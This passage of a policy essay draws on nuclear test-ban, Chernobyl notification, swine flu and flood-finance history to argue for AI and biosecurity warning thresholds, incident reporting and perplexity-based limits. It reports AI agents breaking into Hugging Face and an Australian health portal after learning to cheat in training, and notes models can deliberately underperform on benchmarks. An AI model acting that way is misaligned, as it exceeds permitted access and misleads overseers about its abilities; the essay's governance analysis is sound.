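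The group's work probably shortened the talks and improved the network, but it did not cause the political change that made the talks possible. The group also could not remove the consensus rule, which has slowed the Biological Weapons Convention too. India used the rule to block the finished text at the Geneva conference in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3.

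The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including a very small one in 2006. This is an unusual success for a system built to verify a treaty that is not in force, and it gives governments shared evidence on any country that tests.

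### Chernobyl and the duty to report

The IAEA published two sets of non-binding guidelines on nuclear accidents before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A group of experts met in June 1982 to consider how countries could help one another in an emergency, and the agency published guidelines on assistance in January 1984. In 1985 it published *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, which dealt with radioactive releases that cross borders.

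On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell other countries for two days. On 28 April radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. The guidelines, published fifteen months earlier, had made no visible difference to its behaviour.

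International bodies seem to have been more useful after the Chernobyl explosion. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May to have government experts draft two agreements. The drafts went to a special conference on 24 September, and by 26 September, five months after the explosion, it had adopted both the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The notification convention took effect a month later.

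The two conventions cover the same subjects as the two sets of guidelines, so the experts probably had earlier work to build on. It also helped that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to repair his country's reputation and had called in May for an international warning system, and that the duty to notify was narrow and cost almost nothing. The talks on sharing pathogens and vaccines after COVID-19 have taken far longer, partly because they involve money and manufacturing.

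Under the convention, a government must immediately tell any country that an accident may affect, and must give the time, place and nature of the release. It covers military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention also cannot force a government to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, though Russia denied this. The levels in Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. As in 1986, the world learned of the release because other countries had detectors.

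### How far the comparison holds for AI and biology

The physics of nuclear weapons made all these agreements easier to monitor. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants to produce, and inspectors can weigh the material and compare it with the records. Until 1964, American law allowed only the government to own such material. Other countries can detect explosions from the shaking of the ground and the fallout that reaches them.

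An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), each stored in two bytes, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. A connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in under half an hour. The original would still be there, so nobody could discover the theft by checking for missing files. Private companies hold the most capable models, and training one produces no signal that a neighbouring country can detect.

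Biology is even harder to monitor in one respect, because a laboratory can regrow a large stock of bacteria from a few cells. An inspector therefore learns very little from weighing the material. Scientists have also published the genomes of many dangerous pathogens.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many of them propose or examine an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. The usual objections are that software is hard to monitor, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that governments may have to decide how to control a future technology before it does any visible harm.

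Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are physical, and few companies can make the best ones, so governments can restrict and count them. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz discusses, thinks that focusing inspections on hardware might make verifying AI treaties no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed before. But chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find. And while restricting chips gives governments some control over who can build the next powerful model, it does very little to control who can use one that has already been released. Biology has no equally good point of control, though the companies that make DNA to order come closest.

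Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is useful even if the technologies are not alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It helps people avoid plans that have failed before, and learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy in 1946.

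The second of these reasons is the most convincing. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would probably meet the same response. Borrowed concepts are riskier. One proposal in Hatz's review adapts nuclear deterrence to AI by having rivals threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. A government can usually tell when a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know how close a rival's AI project is to success, so it could attack too early or too late. As for ambition, the plans of 1946 show that governments will discuss radical ideas but may be preparing to build the weapon at the same time.

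Hatz's selection of studies also favours the comparison. The review left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in detail, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Many of the strongest critics publish short articles of that kind. People who have written a long study of nuclear history for the sake of AI policy are likely to have found some use for the comparison.

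Partial measures have a better record than complete control. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post applying the Baruch Plan to AI, suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The test ban of 1963 and the accident conventions fit this pattern, as does the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons without abolishing them. One study in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China may need a similar understanding about AI before they accept limits that either could verify.

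The seismologists' experience is useful mainly as an example of how to work. Experts from rival countries could start testing methods for counting chips, comparing dangerous abilities or tracing an engineered pathogen now, without waiting for a treaty. They would risk revealing more than the seismologists did. An earthquake recording reveals little about a country's weapons, but an explanation of how a safeguard works may reveal how to get around it, or how the system it protects was built. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, which Hatz also reviews, found the same problem with more complex safety technology, where cooperation required much more trust.

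Accident reporting carries over best to AI and biology because it depends least on scarce material. The notification convention already covers accidents at privately run facilities and makes the government responsible for telling other countries. Governments could take on the same duty for serious AI failures and laboratory leaks, and some researchers want to draft such rules, or triggers for action, in advance. Detecting unreported accidents would be harder. Sweden could detect Chernobyl from its own territory. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face noticed and reported it, but an AI failure that stays inside one company, or a leak that infects nobody abroad, may go unnoticed elsewhere. A reporting rule for AI or biology would therefore need protected whistleblowers, outside auditors or inspectors to reveal unreported accidents, as radiation detectors did in 1986.

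## Deciding when an uncertain warning justifies action

A government warned in time still has to decide what to do before it knows how serious the danger is. Comparing the expected benefit of acting with the cost is a sound way to start, but people disagree about the numbers, and those who pay for early action are often not those who gain from it. Governments would avoid some delay if they agreed in advance how to respond to specific evidence. Aid agencies already do this for floods and droughts. AI companies have made similar promises about their own models, but in late 2026 they were still arguing about how to measure whether a model had reached a limit.

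### The basic rule

A government should act on a warning when p × e × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of the harm, e is the share of the loss that the action would avert, L is the loss and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose experts estimate a 1% chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and a programme would avert a fifth of that loss. The programme's expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 trillion = $20 billion, so it is worth funding if it costs less than that.

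A government that faced a hundred separate warnings like this one and spent $20 billion on each would spend $2 trillion. On average, one of the pandemics would arrive, and the programme would avert $2 trillion of the damage. The government would break even, although the money would seem wasted in the other ninety-nine cases. If each programme cost less than $20 billion, the government would come out ahead.

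Officials can also use the rule to calculate how likely the harm must be before a given programme is worthwhile. This threshold is C ÷ (e × L), which is 0.05% for a $1 billion programme in this example. Officials then need to agree only on whether the harm's probability is above or below the threshold.

Even that may not be possible, because forecasters can disagree widely. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. In the example, the lower figure would justify spending $100 million and the higher one $20 billion. A $1 billion programme would therefore be well worth its cost at the higher estimate but ten times too expensive at the lower one.

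The rule also gives a dollar of loss the same weight regardless of who loses it. When South Africa warned other countries about the Omicron variant, southern Africa was hit with flight bans. An action can satisfy the rule for the world as a whole even if the country that has to take it loses heavily, so that country may refuse unless others compensate it.

The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence. Suppose the programme costs $15 billion and acting now gives an expected net gain of $5 billion, but a year of cheap research would settle whether the danger was real. A government that waited would spend the $15 billion only in the one case in a hundred where it was needed, or $150 million on average. If late action still averted a tenth of the loss, the expected gain from waiting would be about $9.9 billion, so waiting would be better. If late action averted only a fiftieth,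 that gain would fall to about $1.9 billion, and acting now would be better.

Research seldom gives such a clear answer on schedule, though rapid briefs like those of the UN AI Panel can shorten the wait. Governments can also pay for measures that keep late action effective, such as making and storing a vaccine, which the United States considered doing in 1976.

### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Richard Krause, who had just become head of the US infectious disease institute, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that doctors reported mild illness apart from one or two deaths. But the virus had spread from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

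The government had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not start again for months. A committee of vaccine experts said a pandemic was possible and recommended vaccinating the population, although one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) quote the argument in a memo to the health secretary that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This argument expresses the decision rule in words, without giving a figure for p.

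Congress provided $137 million, and health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then noticed extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be roughly 450 people. Later studies disagreed about whether the vaccine was linked to the syndrome. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, nobody isolated the virus outside Fort Dix, and the episode damaged public confidence for years.

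The 1976 swine flu warning in the United States was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the virus had disappeared months before the first vaccination. WHO had convened influenza experts that spring and urged countries to watch for new cases and prepare, but it did not recommend mass vaccination. No other country tried to vaccinate everyone, and in hindsight WHO's advice was clearly better.

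Those who ran the American programme reply that nobody could have known in March what would happen. Sencer, who headed the Center for Disease Control and lost his job over the affair, argues with Millar that influenza could have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. The campaign's speed supports their argument, since vaccinating 200 million people at that pace would have taken about ten months. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, who developed the virus strain used in the vaccine, also defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling.

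This is a good defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker defence of starting to inject it in October, after surveillance had found no further spread for months. Each month without further spread lowered the chance of a pandemic, while the risk from the vaccine stayed the same. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that turning the programme into a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

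*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is a review of the decisions, written for the next health secretary. Its closing chapter, *Reflections*, starts from a recommendation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that officials who must decide on very limited data should establish points at which they will formally reconsider. With such a review in September, the United States could have kept the vaccine in storage and continued to watch for the virus.

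### The criticism of WHO after 2009

WHO declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009 over a new H1N1 virus. Most people who caught it had a mild illness, and governments ordered large amounts of vaccine that they did not use. Critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to drop the requirement that it be severe, and some were suspicious of advisers with ties to drug companies. A month before the declaration, WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of a pandemic, after a reporter asked about it.

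WHO said that the phrase was never part of the formal definition. According to IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010), WHO's influenza expert Keiji Fukuda said that the organisation had always recognised that severity mattered but that it was difficult to use in practice. Early in an outbreak, doctors see mostly the sickest patients and cannot tell how many mild cases they have missed.

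Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 programme, also chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's response. In 2011 the committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for lacking a consistent way to describe severity.

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, compared WHO's critics to people who would fault a fire brigade for answering every alarm. The comparison is fair for the alarm itself, which cost little. It fits the vaccine orders less well, because a government cannot easily return millions of doses. A pandemic did occur in 2009, and researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The mistake was to tie expensive purchases to a declaration based on how far the virus had spread, not how dangerous it was.

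### Who bears the cost of early rules

Large companies can often afford rules that small ones cannot. A $5 million safety audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue only 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue half. The usual solution is to exempt small developers. Lawmakers have often done this by covering only models that took a lot of computing power to train.

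That exemption has started to fail. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws assume progress comes from larger training runs, while companies were turning to other methods. According to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses that number as its threshold. An exemption based on a company's revenue would protect start-ups while keeping the leading developers subject to the law.

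The worry that safety rules will deny technology to poorer countries has a long history in the Biological Weapons Convention and a recent example in AI. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian company building a data centre may therefore need permission that an American competitor in the same city does not.

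These rules were meant to stop Chinese companies using chips abroad, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a safety warning. But they show how easily a restriction aimed at one country can affect others and favour companies at home. Supporters of early action can reply that poorer countries often suffer most when a danger arrives, as they did when rich countries kept vaccines for themselves. That reply will persuade few governments unless they help write the rules and get something in return. Narrow measures also help. Screening DNA orders, for example, blocks few legitimate customers.

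Another objection is that speculative harms take attention from present ones, such as biased software or AI-generated fraud. Officials have limited time, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy to make room for more extreme risks. The public seems able to worry about both. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI did not reduce people's concern about its immediate harms. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres and fear of uncontrolled agents merged into one movement after the Hugging Face breach. Work on extreme risks could still compete with existing enforcement for a regulator's budget, so governments should fund it separately.

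### Agreeing on actions before the evidence arrives

Much of the delay after a warning comes from arguing about what to do and who should pay. Governments can settle these questions before a warning comes by agreeing on what to measure, what reading would trigger action, what the action would be and where the money would come from. Fair terms are easier to agree on before anyone knows which country will have the outbreak or which company will have the accident.

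Food crises show why it matters to decide when a warning justifies action. In Somalia, a US-funded famine warning service issued its first alerts in August 2010, but most of the aid money came after the UN declared a famine eleven months later. About 258,000 people died. Aid agencies have since set up funds that pay out when a forecast passes an agreed threshold.

One of the best-studied cases is the 2020 flood season in Bangladesh. The UN had decided in advance that a forecast of severe flooding about ten days ahead would start preparations, and a forecast about five days ahead would release the money. When the second forecast came in early July, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing (*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*,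 2021). Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating somewhat better.

This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence that paying early is better than paying late, because the comparison group got no money. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated benefits of $2.50 to about $7 for each dollar it spent on early action in several countries, but it was judging its own programmes.

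A badly chosen threshold can leave people without help. During the 2015–16 drought in Malawi, millions of people needed food aid, but an African Union insurance scheme at first paid nothing because its model was based on a slower-maturing type of maize than farmers were growing. The insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money arrived long after the harvest had failed.

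Floods and droughts are common enough for forecasters to test a threshold against decades of records. Nobody has such records for engineered pandemics or runaway AI systems, so early triggers for these should start modest, reversible actions, such as extra testing or the release of emergency funds. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed the overreaction to the 2009 pandemic on WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". A review date, like the one the American auditors wanted, would let officials stop an action when the evidence changes.

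Pre-agreed triggers fix the last step between a warning and a response, when someone has to act. Governments would probably accept triggers that release money or require them to share information. They are much less likely to accept automatic restrictions on their own industries, because they would be giving up in advance their power to block such decisions.

### Thresholds set by AI companies

Several AI companies already use triggers of this kind. They have promised to add safeguards to a model, or withhold it, if it may have a dangerous ability. The biological safeguards introduced in 2025 followed from such promises.

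The main advantage of company policies is that they needed no treaty, but a company can also change its own policy. In the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A company that stops alone may also lose ground to its rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They say OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes a limit.

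### The argument over perplexity

A shared limit requires an agreed way to measure what is being limited. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

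OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

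The measure is appealing because it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. But the proposal is unfinished. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not say who would verify that developers had reached the monitoring milestone.

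Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He mainly objects that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. ITHome gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

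| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score (higher means more capable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning, so the two agree on that gap but disagree about how much a limit should depend on perplexity.

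Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer near the limit could, for instance, move useful material from pretraining into a later stage. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat for a higher score. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had cheated in this way.

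Companies' results are also hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Developers would need to test their models on the same text, but if they published it, models could train on it. A neutral body could keep the text secret and run the tests, though companies would have to give it access to their most valuable models.

There is still a case for using perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says it misses at least half the picture but calls it highly useful. He quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than counting computing power, since companies keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies spend on improving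 AI. To prevent companies from relabelling this work, they would count doubtful activities towards the limit. Such a limit would slow progress more directly, but auditors would have to see how a company uses its computers.

Kaplan suggests combining indexes such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, with outside auditors inside companies and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. This plan is better because perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining and a model can deliberately do badly on a benchmark, so a company would find it harder to stay within both limits at once. However, more harmless models would trigger a pause.

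A shared yardstick would mainly help people weigh the evidence, and publishing the scores helps give outsiders information that companies used to keep secret, but neither makes anyone stop. Governments could require companies to stop, but President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

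The United States might not need a global agreement to slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down too. That makes a national limit more plausible, though a government that sees AI as a race will hesitate to rely on such an estimate.

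### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a much smaller agreement to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

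If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital, China might think it was a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

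But a government can warn another only about incidents it knows of. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that the United States and China would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. By 17 November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

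A channel between the US and China would also leave out other countries. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Australia would not have received a warning through such a channel. By contrast, the convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a government to notify any country that a nuclear accident could affect.

The channel helps get information from those who hold it, and both governments have already accepted it, probably because it requires little of them and involves no inspections. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip rules among the strains on that relationship. However, either government could require its own companies to report serious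 incidents without the other's permission, and without such a requirement the two may have little information to share through the channel.
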